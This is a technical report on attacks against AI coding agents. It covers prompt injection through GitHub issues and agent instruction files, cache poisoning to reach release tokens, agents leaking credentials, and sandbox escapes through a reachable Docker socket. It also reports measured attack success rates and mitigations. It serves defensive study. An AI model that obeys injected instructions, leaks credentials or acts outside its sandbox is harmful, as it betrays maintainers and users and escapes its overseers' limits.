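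AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within two days. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw, and says no inappropriate code entered the repositories. AWS attributes the problem to the settings of individual projects, not to CodeBuild itself. That is fair for the filters, but Wiz points out that CodeBuild by default keeps repository credentials in the build's memory, where an attacker may find a way around the protections.

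Wiz's finding did not involve a coding agent, but it helps in judging the remedies for the Amazon Q compromise. Wiz exploited gaps in both the account filter and the memory protection, after which only the token's own permissions could limit the damage. Wiz recommends giving each CodeBuild project a separate token with minimal permissions. AWS has also added an option to delay a pull request's build until someone approves it in a comment, though outside contributors then have to wait for their test results.

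### How Cline's issue sorter could reach its release job

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues in the company's public repository. The workflow used Anthropic's GitHub Action, set to let any GitHub user start the agent, and gave Claude a shell. The job's GITHUB_TOKEN could edit issues but only read the code. The only other secret in the job was an Anthropic API key.

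Security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan) that a stranger could use an issue's title to make Claude run their code. When Khan tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the code in every attempt. Judging by the workflow's permissions, the stranger could then have edited issues and stolen the API key. Khan found that they could also have reached Cline's release credentials through the build cache.

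A build cache stores files such as libraries so that each job doesn't have to download them again. On GitHub, a job looks for cached files from its own branch first and then from the default branch, according to GitHub's documentation. Issue workflows run on the default branch, so the sorting job could write to the same part of the cache that Cline's nightly release job read.

The sorting job could do this even if its workflow did not mention caching. In *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), GitHub explains that jobs receive a separate token for the cache. Until June 2026, that token allowed reading and writing, whatever event had started the workflow. Someone who checked only the permissions of the job's GITHUB_TOKEN would have missed this access.

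The nightly job restored its libraries from the cache and ran code from them. It also held the tokens for publishing Cline's software on npm and two extension marketplaces, so an attacker who could choose the cache's contents could run code with access to those tokens. Anyone who controlled the sorting job could therefore do anything the nightly job could, even though the two jobs shared no repository or publishing token.

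GitHub does not let a job overwrite a saved cache entry, and the sorting job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub removes old entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, so an attacker could overfill the cache to force out the genuine files, then save replacements. In November 2025 GitHub began removing excess entries immediately instead of once a day, which Khan says made such attacks much easier.

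Cline's production release job did not use the cache, but this offered little protection because the nightly job's tokens could also publish production versions. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a particular extension. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for its nightly and production releases.

### The unauthorised release of 17 February

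Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several times to reach Cline, and published the findings on 9 February after getting no response. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, that the company deleted the wrong npm token. An npm page that lists an organisation's tokens showed none active, but the exposed token still worked. On 10 February Khan passed on a message from someone who claimed to hold valid Cline credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

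At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The tool is normally downloaded around 90,000 times a week, or about 4,300 times in eight hours, according to a Socket report excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The altered version therefore seems to have spread through ordinary installations. Some of the downloads may have come from build machines, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

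The package differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added installation script. The script installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can have access to its terminal and files. Rizwan describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. Likhith, writing for StepSecurity, considers it dangerous to install secretly, because it can run in the background with access to the user's credentials. Neither reports that the attacker used any of these installations. But the users had not agreed to install another agent, and the attacker could have put far more harmful software in the same script.

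Nobody has shown publicly that the attacker came in through the issue-sorting agent. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool Khan had published earlier. Khan calls the sorting workflow the most obvious way in but doesn't claim to know that the attacker used it. Rizwan presents the flaw as the cause but cites no malicious issue or log from the sorting job.

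It is also unclear whether Cline still needed the stolen token. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, which Nx also adopted and which needs no stored token. Khan, however, lists an npm token among the nightly job's secrets. If no job still used that token, it gave access that the pipeline didn't need. The switch from trusted publishing to an ordinary account helped Likhith's company flag the release within 14 minutes.

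### Which narrower grant would have broken each chain

The attacker at Amazon targeted the coding agent as a means of attacking its users, while at Cline an agent was the likely entry point.

| | Amazon Q Developer | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider submitted | A pull request | Probably an issue |
| What processed it | An automatic build | An agent with a shell |
| Credential the attacker reached | A GitHub token that could change the code | An npm token that could publish the package |
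| Time before a clean version | About 31 hours | About 8 hours |
| What the release tried to do | Make the user's agent delete files and cloud resources | Install another agent |
| Narrower grant that would have broken the chain | A build token that could not change the code | Read-only cache access for the sorting job |

In the Amazon case, a more careful model could have refused only on the users' machines, after the malicious release had reached them. At Cline, it could have refused to run the stranger's code, but once that code was in the cache, the nightly job would run it without involving a model.

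If the stolen token had lacked permission to change Amazon's code, the attacker could not have committed anything with it. Requiring a review for every change to the main branch might also have stopped the attacker, but only if the token's account could not bypass the rule, and the account in Wiz's test was an administrator. In The Stack, Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard recommended short-lived credentials, which would have helped only if the attacker really took the token in late June and waited until mid-July to use it.

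GitHub did not offer read-only cache access at the time, so Cline could not have restricted its sorting job that way. On 26 June 2026, GitHub introduced the restriction for jobs that use the default branch's cache and start from events outsiders can trigger. That description should cover a workflow that starts when someone opens an issue, although the announcement's examples mention comments and not new issues. Affected jobs can restore files from the cache but can't save new ones, so some teams need a separate workflow to update the cache.

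Cline had other ways to break the chain. Khan advised it to remove the sorting agent's shell access and to stop using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. Without a shell, the agent would have been much harder to exploit, though its remaining tools might still have exposed something, as Claude Code's file-reading tool later did. Leaving the cache out of the release jobs is more dependable because it works no matter which other job an attacker controls, and it adds only a few minutes to each build. Cline made this change on 9 February and removed the sorting workflow altogether.

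Cline now publishes all its npm packages through trusted publishing and no longer keeps a long-lived npm token. This would have blocked the February release, which relied on a token that still worked outside the pipeline. Malicious code running inside the approved release job could still publish, just as it could obtain a cloud role.

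## How common exposed agent workflows are on GitHub

Many projects on GitHub pass strangers' text to a language model much as Cline's issue sorter did. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched public repositories for such workflows and judged 496 exploitable by an outsider. The flaw, which they call agentic workflow injection, occurs when text from an issue, pull request or comment enters a model's prompt and then influences what the workflow does with its own permissions.

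### How a stranger's text takes effect

Wang and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a simplified workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository. When somebody opens an issue, one job gives the issue's title and text to Codex and asks which labels fit. Another job reads the answer and applies the labels with a script. A setting lets any GitHub user start the workflow.

A stranger's text can do harm in two ways. In the pattern that Wang and colleagues call prompt-to-agent, an agent uses its own tools to carry out instructions in the text. In prompt-to-script, the text influences the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer. Taking away the model's tools would not prevent prompt-to-script, because the script has its own permissions.

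GitHub's official template for summarising new issues had a prompt-to-script flaw. It inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command, so a stranger who could influence the summary could make part of it run as code. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but many projects had already copied it. Wang and colleagues found the old version in 93 of the workflows their tool reported.

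### How TaintAWI follows the text

The tool, TaintAWI, analyzes workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks every value an outsider can control and everything those values flow into. This requires information about which inputs of an action become part of the model's prompt and which outputs contain the model's answer. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract this information from the files and documentation of 1,033 actions. They checked 100 of the resulting records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

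Let S be the values that outsiders control, such as an issue's title, and K the operations in later scripts that can change something, such as editing an issue. For an action A, let P(A) be its prompt inputs and O(A) its outputs. If x → y means that data can flow from x to y, TaintAWI looks for these paths:

- prompt-to-agent: s → p, where s ∈ S, p ∈ P(A) and A is an agent with tools
- prompt-to-script: s → p and o → k, where s ∈ S, p ∈ P(A), o ∈ O(A) and k ∈ K

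Nothing in the workflow file connects the prompt (p) to the answer (o), because the model comes between them. TaintAWI therefore assumes that any untrusted text in the prompt can influence the whole answer. Without this assumption, the tool found only 103 of the 496 cases.

TaintAWI then discards workflows that an outsider cannot exploit, such as those that accept requests only from people with write access. A prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions does not count as protection. Of 881 workflows with at least one path, 362 had an effective check on who could start them, which left 519 reports. Wang and colleagues reviewed every report by hand and rejected 23. "Confirmed" means that they judged a workflow exploitable, assuming an attacker who can open issues and pull requests or post comments but cannot change workflow files or settings.

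### What the confirmed cases would have allowed

About 3.7% of the 13,392 workflows searched, which came from 10,792 repositories, had a confirmed flaw. Other people had already reported 153 of these flaws, but maintainers had not fixed them, and 343 were previously unknown. The rate varied greatly between actions, as the study's counts for five of them show.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share | Built-in option to restrict callers |
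|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Base Action | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| OpenAI's Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

AI Inference normally just sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, so almost four-fifths of the confirmed cases involve a single model call rather than a coding agent. The 103 prompt-to-agent cases are closer to what happened at Anthropic and Cline.

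Only 21 of the 1,033 actions offered explicit control over who may start them. This low share overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions did not use a language model and only 160 were agents. The 21 also include Claude Code Action, by far the most widely used.

The possible damage varied too. In 391 of the 496 cases, an outsider could have influenced something the workflow writes to GitHub, which may mean only a wrong label or comment. The outsider's text could have affected shell commands or other tools in 307 cases and files in 81, and in four it could have caused data to be sent out over the network. These categories overlap. Wang and colleagues do not count how many cases would have let an outsider change code or steal a credential, so 496 is not the number of projects an outsider could have taken over.

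Attackers can use even a job that only chooses labels as an entry point. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, describe an attack that starts with prompt injection in the Codex labelling workflow and moves through the build cache towards the Codex npm package. Khan found a similar route at Cline.

Many of the affected projects are probably little used. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories with at least one star (a GitHub user's bookmark) or one successful workflow run. The other 156 presumably had neither. For 102 of the 187, maintainers offered no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers first asked them to provide one. The researchers formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases, and OpenAI acknowledged the flaw in its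 labelling workflow.

### What the count leaves out

TaintAWI's precision is the share of its reports that the reviewers confirmed:

496 / 519 = 95.6%.

The tool therefore raised few false alarms, as judged by the people who built it, but this does not show how many exploitable workflows it missed. To gauge this, Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real cases. If that rate holds for all such alerts, TaintAWI missed roughly 60 to 190 cases, depending on how much the scanners' alerts overlap. This estimate excludes any flaws that every scanner missed.

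TaintAWI probably also misses workflows that give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. Wang and colleagues recommend this design to maintainers, but their tool tracks an issue's text and apparently not its number. The agent still reads the stranger's text, and Anthropic's issue sorter fetched issues this way when RyotaK exploited it. Daelman warns in *PromptPwnd* that if strangers can start the workflow, an attacker can almost always get Claude to leak a privileged token, even when Claude fetches their text itself. The figure for Claude Code Action may therefore be low partly because TaintAWI misses these workflows.

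The study also leaves out private repositories, forks, and workflows that start an agent from the command line without an action. The number of agent workflows now appears to be much larger. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 files that mentioned Claude Code Action. That is almost six times the number in Wang and colleagues' collection, though differences in search method may explain some of the increase.

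The 496 cases also don't measure how often attackers exploit such workflows, because Wang and colleagues looked for flaws, not signs of intrusion. Secrets can reach public repositories without any attack on a workflow. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a file where Claude Code stores approved commands.

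### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues examined far fewer workflows, but actually ran attacks on them. Their program, GitInject, creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits a malicious issue or pull request, and checks what the agent does. They tried eleven kinds of attack on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations that Isbarov and colleagues tried on GitHub, 15 succeeded with at least one model:

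| Aim of the attack | Successful combinations |
|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 of 10 |
| Make an automatic reviewer overlook a security flaw | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 of 4 |

The researchers ran each combination five times per model, and the five results always agreed. With so few runs, five failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. The overall result is also weak evidence of how common exposed workflows are, because the researchers picked both the workflows and the attacks.

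More models followed malicious instructions placed in a project's instruction file than in the text of an issue or pull request. Six of the nine models ignored every attempt to steal data or sway a review through issue or pull request text. Coding agents also read project instructions from a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. If a workflow downloads a contributor's branch, it may get the contributor's version of that file, which the harness then presents to the model as guidance from the maintainers. Seven of the nine models followed malicious instructions placed there, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. The seven included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most capable model in the test, and two models that resisted everything in Claude's other channels. The test did not include the newer Claude models from the evaluation that Willison discussed.

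Isbarov and colleagues argue that simulated tests miss what determines whether such attacks succeed. They compared GitInject with three simulators on 69 cases, of which 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted four of the 14 successes and wrongly predicted success in eight other cases. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they were right in 80% of cases but detected none of the successful attacks. The simulators had no realistic runner. On GitHub, for example, the step that downloads the code may leave the job's token on disk, where an agent can find it, whereas a simulated shell returns nothing.

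The comparison favours GitInject, because most of the test tasks depended on details of GitHub's runners that the simulators were not designed to reproduce. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a simulator with those details to do better. Live tests can also rule out attacks that otherwise look serious. One attack through test logs worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but the workflow did not start when the researchers tried the attack from an outsider's fork.

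### Which settings stopped the attacks

Isbarov and colleagues then tested several settings against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and checked whether the agents could still complete five ordinary reviews.

| Setting | Attacks that still worked | Reviews that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Do not leave the job's token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
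| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including agent instructions, before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All of the above | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to do it. This does not protect the API key that the harness uses to call the model. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the tested thefts of that key, but it cannot stop an attack that only aims to make the reviewer overlook a flaw.

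Accepting only trusted authors worked best, but it denies automatic reviews to everyone else. Removing Markdown files keeps the service open to strangers, but it also hides legitimate changes to documentation, and agents may read instructions from other kinds of files. Advice-only permissions prevent the agent from merging bad code by itself, but all nine attacks still worked because the agent could leak a credential or give a misleading review.

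### Demonstrations against the vendors' products

Between December 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published three sets of attacks on well-known agents. Daelman, who works for the security company Aikido, used a private copy of Google's repository and test credentials to show that a public issue could make Gemini CLI reveal credentials. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same weakness, but does not name them.

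In April, Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", an attack that used GitHub comments and titles both to instruct agents and to extract stolen credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describe the results. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) summarises attacks that Novee Security presented in August on workflows in the agent vendors' own repositories. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex, all of which the vendors fixed before publication.

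| Work | Product | What the attacker could reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd, December 2025 | Gemini CLI | Gemini API key, GITHUB_TOKEN and a Google Cloud token | Google fixed the workflow within four days |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and GITHUB_TOKEN | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and blocked one command |
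| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key | Google added protective instructions to the prompt |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | GitHub Copilot Agent | Four credentials, including GITHUB_TOKEN | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation |
| Novee, August 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Anthropic released several patches |
| Novee, August 2026 | Gemini CLI | Gemini API key and GitHub token | Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and changed which input the tool trusts when it runs unattended |
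| Novee, August 2026 | Codex | Instructions for later agent runs in the same workflow | OpenAI separated the stages of its workflow |

The April fixes left the agents with much the same rights. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had not changed the tools available to Gemini, and that Anthropic should have allowed only the tools a security review needs instead of blocking one command. Elad Meged of Novee, who had a similar experience with Claude Code, says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that each patch fixed the reported flaw but also showed where to look next. GitHub had published plans for more general limits in March, before Guan's disclosure. According to Techzine, they include secrets restricted to particular uses and a firewall for outgoing connections from Actions.

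SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports an estimate by the company Novee, based on its own research, that over 100 public repositories have configurations similar to those it attacked. The study by Wang and colleagues gives a much better idea of how common the problem is.

### How much the default limits help

GitHub and the vendors can reply that their defaults already block many of these attacks, because GitHub limits forked pull requests and the Claude and Codex actions check for write access.

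GitHub's rule about forks limits what GitInject shows. Isbarov and colleagues ran their Claude and Codex reviews on the pull_request event. GitHub normally withholds the API key when a pull request comes from a fork of a public repository, and the agent cannot call its model without a key, so a stranger probably could not repeat those attacks on the unchanged workflows. For Gemini, they switched to pull_request_target, which does supply secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning, but maintainers who want automatic reviews of strangers' code have a reason to use it.

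The fork rule does not cover issues. Of the 496 cases that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 429 involved issues and 50 involved pull requests.

Restricting callers also protects workflows that read issues, and it seems to work best as a default. Of the 881 workflows in which untrusted text could reach a model, 335 had an effective check built into the action, while only 56 had one that maintainers added to the workflow. Daelman notes that a maintainer would have to weaken two separate settings to make Codex vulnerable.

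However, maintainers have to switch the check off if they want an agent to sort strangers' issues, as OpenAI did for its labelling workflow. The check also covers only the person who starts the agent. In Guan's attack on Copilot, a maintainer had to assign the issue to the agent, but the malicious instructions were in a hidden comment that the maintainer would not normally see.

If strangers can start a workflow, its safety depends on what the agent can reach and how carefully later steps check the agent's output. An official Google example for sorting issues checked that the model had chosen permitted labels, but not that it had applied them to the right issues. An attacker could therefore use an injected instruction to relabel any issue or pull request in the repository. More than 100 workflows had been copied or adapted from the example, which Google has since fixed.

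## What a reachable Docker socket allows

The attackers in the GitHub cases mostly had to find a token or a key, but a process that can connect to a container socket can usually take control of the whole machine without either. Developers often let agents use Docker, the most common container system, for ordinary reasons.

### How a request to Docker becomes root access

According to How-To Geek, Docker has three parts: a daemon, an API and a command-line client. The daemon runs containers and builds images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. Developers type commands into the client, which does little more than send requests to the daemon through the API. On Linux, these requests normally pass through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to communicate.

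According to Docker's security documentation, the daemon needs root privileges unless it runs in "rootless" mode, but a process calling it through the socket does not. If the process requests a container with a host directory mounted, the daemon mounts the directory using its own privileges. Docker does not limit which directory the process can choose. If it chooses the host's root directory, the container can change any file on the machine. Docker therefore advises that only trusted users should control the daemon.

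Linux checks whether a process may connect to the Docker socket, but not which requests it then sends, so the permission that lets a process list containers also lets it take over the host. By default, the socket belongs to root and to a user group named docker. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* warns that members of this group can gain elevated privileges. A developer who joined the group to avoid typing a password gives the same access to every agent started from that account.

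Docker's usual restrictions on containers do not prevent this. Docker removes most of root's special powers from processes inside a container. This protects the host from a program in a container that somebody else configured, but a caller on the socket chooses the configuration. Docker can also map a container's root user to an ordinary account on the host. This feature is off by default, and Docker recommends it as a defence against programs that break out of a container. It does much less against a caller on the socket, because the daemon still runs as root and the caller can normally ask for a container without the mapping.

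The Docker daemon is another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The compiler was never supposed to overwrite the billing file, but attaching host directories is a documented Docker feature that many projects rely on, so a software update cannot simply remove the problem.

Mounting the socket read-only does not limit what a container can do through it. The mount stops the container from deleting or renaming the socket file, but requests travel over a connection and do not change the file, so the container can still use the daemon to create or delete anything. Making the interface itself read-only requires a proxy in front of the daemon that checks each request and refuses any that would change something.

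### Which machine the caller controls

Root on the host means root on the machine where the daemon runs. On an ordinary Linux installation, that machine is the developer's own computer. On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs the daemon inside a Linux virtual machine, so root there does not make the caller an administrator of the Mac or PC.

The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Docker Desktop shares the user's files with the virtual machine so that containers can work on them. For example, *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), from the US vulnerability database NVD, describes a flaw in Cursor on macOS that allowed an agent to read and write the user's home directory and run commands on the Mac with the user's rights. The agent did not become root on the Mac, but it could do anything the developer could do from a shell.

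On a build runner, the danger of a reachable Docker socket depends on how long the machine lasts. The socket adds little risk on GitHub's own short-lived runners, where a job usually has administrator rights anyway. A team's own runner may keep running between jobs, so an agent with access to the socket could leave behind a program that reads the credentials of the next job, which might be a deployment.

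Containers can also reach the Docker API without the socket file. Docker warns that if a team exposes the API over a network, containers may still reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines. Checking that the socket file isn't mounted in the agent's container therefore doesn't rule out access to the API.

### Why developers grant it anyway

Many projects cannot be tested without containers. If the product is a container image, the agent has to build and start it to see whether a change works. Tests may also need a real database, and libraries such as Testcontainers start one in a container for each test run. Larger projects use Docker Compose, which starts several containers together from one configuration file.

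An earlier version of Docker's agent sandbox offered access to the socket as an option. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, the guide to that version, says this let the agent build images and run Compose projects. It also warns that the agent could control every container on the host and might escape the sandbox, and advises using the option only with fully trusted code. Few projects meet that condition, because even the failing unit test in the first example loads libraries written by strangers.

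Development containers and self-hosted runners can also need the host's Docker socket. They often run the developer's tools or the build job in a container, and if those tools have to start more containers, the nearest available daemon is the host's. Even a setup meant to confine an agent can involve sharing the socket. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* instructs users to share the host's socket with the container if they already run Gemini CLI in Docker and want to use its sandbox too. The inner sandbox may restrict the agent's tools, but any other program in the outer container can then control the host.

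Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that giving Claude Code's sandbox access to the Docker socket effectively grants access to the host. Docker commands do not work inside the sandbox, so the page tells users who need them to run them outside it, where the usual permission rules apply. A developer who approves a Docker command without noticing which directory it mounts can still grant as much access as one who shares the socket.

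### The default in ai-jail

ai-jail is an open-source sandbox for coding agents. AkitaOnRails' *ai-jail* (2026) shows it running Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. On Linux it relies on bubblewrap, a program that gives a process a restricted view of the system.

Before version 1.16.0, ai-jail attached the host's Docker socket whenever it found one, without warning users or asking them. In AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), the maintainer explains that agents often need Docker Compose to start a test database, and that attaching the socket automatically saved users some configuration. Docs.rs' *ai-jail 1.13.0*, a copy of the documentation for an earlier version, lists this behaviour among the things "intentionally open by default" and gives the option that turns it off.

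On 25 July 2026 the user mdindoffer reported this as a sandbox escape and showed that an agent could read any file on the host as root. ai-jail had hidden the home directory, blocked chosen paths and applied several Linux kernel restrictions. These all worked as intended on the agent's own processes, but the Docker daemon opened the files, and it ran outside the sandbox.

AkitaOnRails released ai-jail 1.16.0 the same day. The tool now keeps the Docker socket out of the sandbox unless the user requests it with a command-line option or a line in the project's configuration file. If the user does, ai-jail warns that this amounts to giving the sandboxed process root on the host. Its strictest mode has never attached the socket.

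AkitaOnRails knew the socket was dangerous and said so in the documentation, but now calls the default a design mistake and a vulnerability. This seems right, since people install a sandbox so they don't have to examine every way out of it. The change protects everyone who never needed Docker, and the others have to add one line of configuration. Those who opt in, including AkitaOnRails, who needs the socket in a few projects, still grant access as broad as before.

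Keeping the choice in a project file has a weakness also seen in the Amazon Q extension. Unless ai-jail prevents it, a stranger's repository could already contain the line, or an agent could add it for the next session. The warning would then be the user's only chance to notice. Storing the setting outside the project would avoid this, but the developer would have to maintain it separately for each project.

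### Three answers to the same report

Also in July 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported that agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could act outside their sandboxes through a reachable Docker daemon. The sandboxes restricted the agents' own processes, but not what the daemon did at the agents' request. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* lists this as one of seven findings. In several of them, trusted programs outside a sandbox acted on an agent's behalf.

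The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw, according to Pillar Security's *One Docker Socket to Rule Them All*. Cursor treated it as a high-severity problem and fixed it in version 3.0.0. OpenAI paid a bounty but classified the report as informational, because an agent in Codex needs an explicit network permission to reach Docker. The Gemini CLI team considered the behaviour documented. Techzine wrote that the issue had been resolved in all three products, which seems inconsistent with the responses from OpenAI and the Gemini CLI team.

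Cursor's answer makes the vendor responsible for the sandbox's boundary, whatever else the user has installed. The flaw affected Macs with Docker Desktop and a command-line tool for development containers, when the agent ran in a mode that relies on the sandbox instead of asking before each command. Many developers have both programs for other work. They did not have to attach a socket deliberately to be exposed, and they had little reason to suspect that installing the programs weakened Cursor's sandbox.

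OpenAI's answer is that users move the boundary themselves when they change a setting. This is fair for Codex's defaults, since commands have no network access until the user allows it. But OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, describes two separate controls. One turns on the network, and the other filters connections and blocks any Unix socket the user has not listed. The second is off by default, so a developer who turns on the network to let the agent download a library seems to let it reach Docker as well. Few people would expect network permission to include access to a program on their own machine that can read their files.

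Google's answer relies on users to read the documentation and then set the boundary. Gemini CLI offers six sandbox profiles on macOS. The default confines writes to the project but allows network access and broad file reads, and Google's description of it does not mention that a local daemon could write elsewhere. In 2025, responding to a different flaw, Google said that anyone who runs Gemini CLI without a sandbox sees a persistent red warning (SC Media). That warning does not help users who have turned the sandbox on and believe it limits writes to the project.

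AkitaOnRails started from much the same position as Google but abandoned it when somebody demonstrated the consequences. Documentation is a reasonable way to explain access that users choose to grant, but it is a poor substitute for a boundary when that access is on by default or comes with an unrelated program.

Company administrators can require Claude Code's sandbox on every developer's machine, but they cannot stop a developer from adding Docker to the commands that run outside it. To prevent the agent from reaching Docker this way, they have to restrict access to the Docker daemon itself, for example by keeping developers' accounts out of the docker group.

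### Why filtering requests is difficult

A team that needs Docker but does not want to give the agent control of the host can filter the agent's requests to the Docker daemon. For ai-jail, mdindoffer suggested a proxy between the agent and the daemon that would let a container use only directories the agent could already write to. AkitaOnRails is considering this for a future version and names two existing proxies that can block unwanted directories and kinds of request.

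If the agent has to start containers, a filter has to check the settings in the body of each request as well as the kind of request. Depending on those settings, the same kind of request can start a harmless test database or attach the host's whole file system. The filter also has to refuse extra privileges, host devices and access to other people's containers. If it allows directories by name, it has to check where links inside them lead, as the deletion through Windows junctions showed.

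Docker lets administrators install authorization plugins, which check requests before the daemon carries them out. Docker's *CVE-2026-34040* describes a flaw in this mechanism. An attacker could craft a request that the daemon passed to the plugin without its body, which contains the request's settings. The plugin might then approve a request it would otherwise have refused, and the daemon could carry it out in full.

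The flaw only affects installations that rely on such plugins to inspect the body. Docker rates the basic likelihood of exploitation as low. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026) lists version 29.3.1 as the fix and no known exploitation as of 1 April. According to the advisory, the flaw stems from an incomplete fix for an earlier one from 2024.

A separate proxy does not rely on the daemon to forward requests, so this flaw would not affect it. The proxy must still interpret each request as the daemon does, including features added in later versions. Docker advised users who could not update immediately to give API access only to trusted parties. A filter can help prevent mistakes and make attacks harder, but an agent that reads strangers' text should also have another safeguard to limit the damage if the filter fails.

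### Alternatives to sharing the host's socket

The alternatives differ most in what a hostile program could reach. In the table, "privileged nested daemon" means a second Docker daemon running inside a container that lacks most of Docker's usual restrictions.

| Arrangement | What the agent can still do | What it can reach | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No socket | Edit code and run tests that need no containers | Whatever its own account and sandbox allow | Image builds, and tests that start their own databases |
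| Filtering proxy | Make the requests that the rules allow | Containers and directories covered by the rules; possibly the whole host if the filter has a gap | Tools that need a request the rules leave out |
| Rootless Docker or Podman | Build images and run most containers | Everything open to the account that runs the containers, often the developer's own files and keys | Some networking, and images that expect real root rights |
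| Privileged nested daemon | Build images and run containers separately from the host's | Usually the host, if a program tries to break out | Reuse of the host's images and containers; the setup is also more complicated |
| Separate daemon in a disposable virtual machine | Build images and run containers freely | The virtual machine, the shared project, permitted network addresses and any credentials brought in | Use of containers and images already on the host |
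| Builder that needs no daemon | Build images | The build's files and credentials | Running the finished product or a test database |

For many tasks, the agent needs a database but not control of Docker. The developer can start the database before the session and give the agent its address and a password that works nowhere else. This is inconvenient when the agent must change the database's container settings and test the result, but it removes the largest grant of authority, access to the Docker socket, without special software.

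Podman is an alternative to Docker that normally runs containers under the user's account, without a central root daemon. AkitaOnRails recommends it on Linux, with Docker's rootless mode as the second choice, but notes that Podman's Docker-compatible socket causes trouble for Testcontainers and some editor extensions. Complicated Compose projects can also be hard to move to Podman. Either option keeps an agent from becoming root on the host. On a developer's laptop, however, the files most worth stealing belong to the developer, and a sandboxed agent could still reach them through the rootless socket. Running the rootless daemon under a separate account that owns nothing else would protect them, but would require some work with file permissions when both accounts use the same project.

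A privileged nested daemon protects the host better from accidents than from attacks. An agent that mistakenly deletes every container it can see will delete only the nested ones. But the daemon's container has enough privileges for a hostile program to reach the host. Docker says that running Docker inside Docker either weakens isolation in this way or makes the setup more complex.

Docker now promotes a separate daemon inside a small virtual machine for agents that need containers. Docker has an interest in promoting its own product, but the design does address the cause of the problem. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a guide for the university's developers, explains that the agent's Docker commands go to a daemon that exists only in that virtual machine. Root access there does not let the agent control the host's daemon, containers or images. The virtual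 machine contains the project's files and only the secrets the user brings in.

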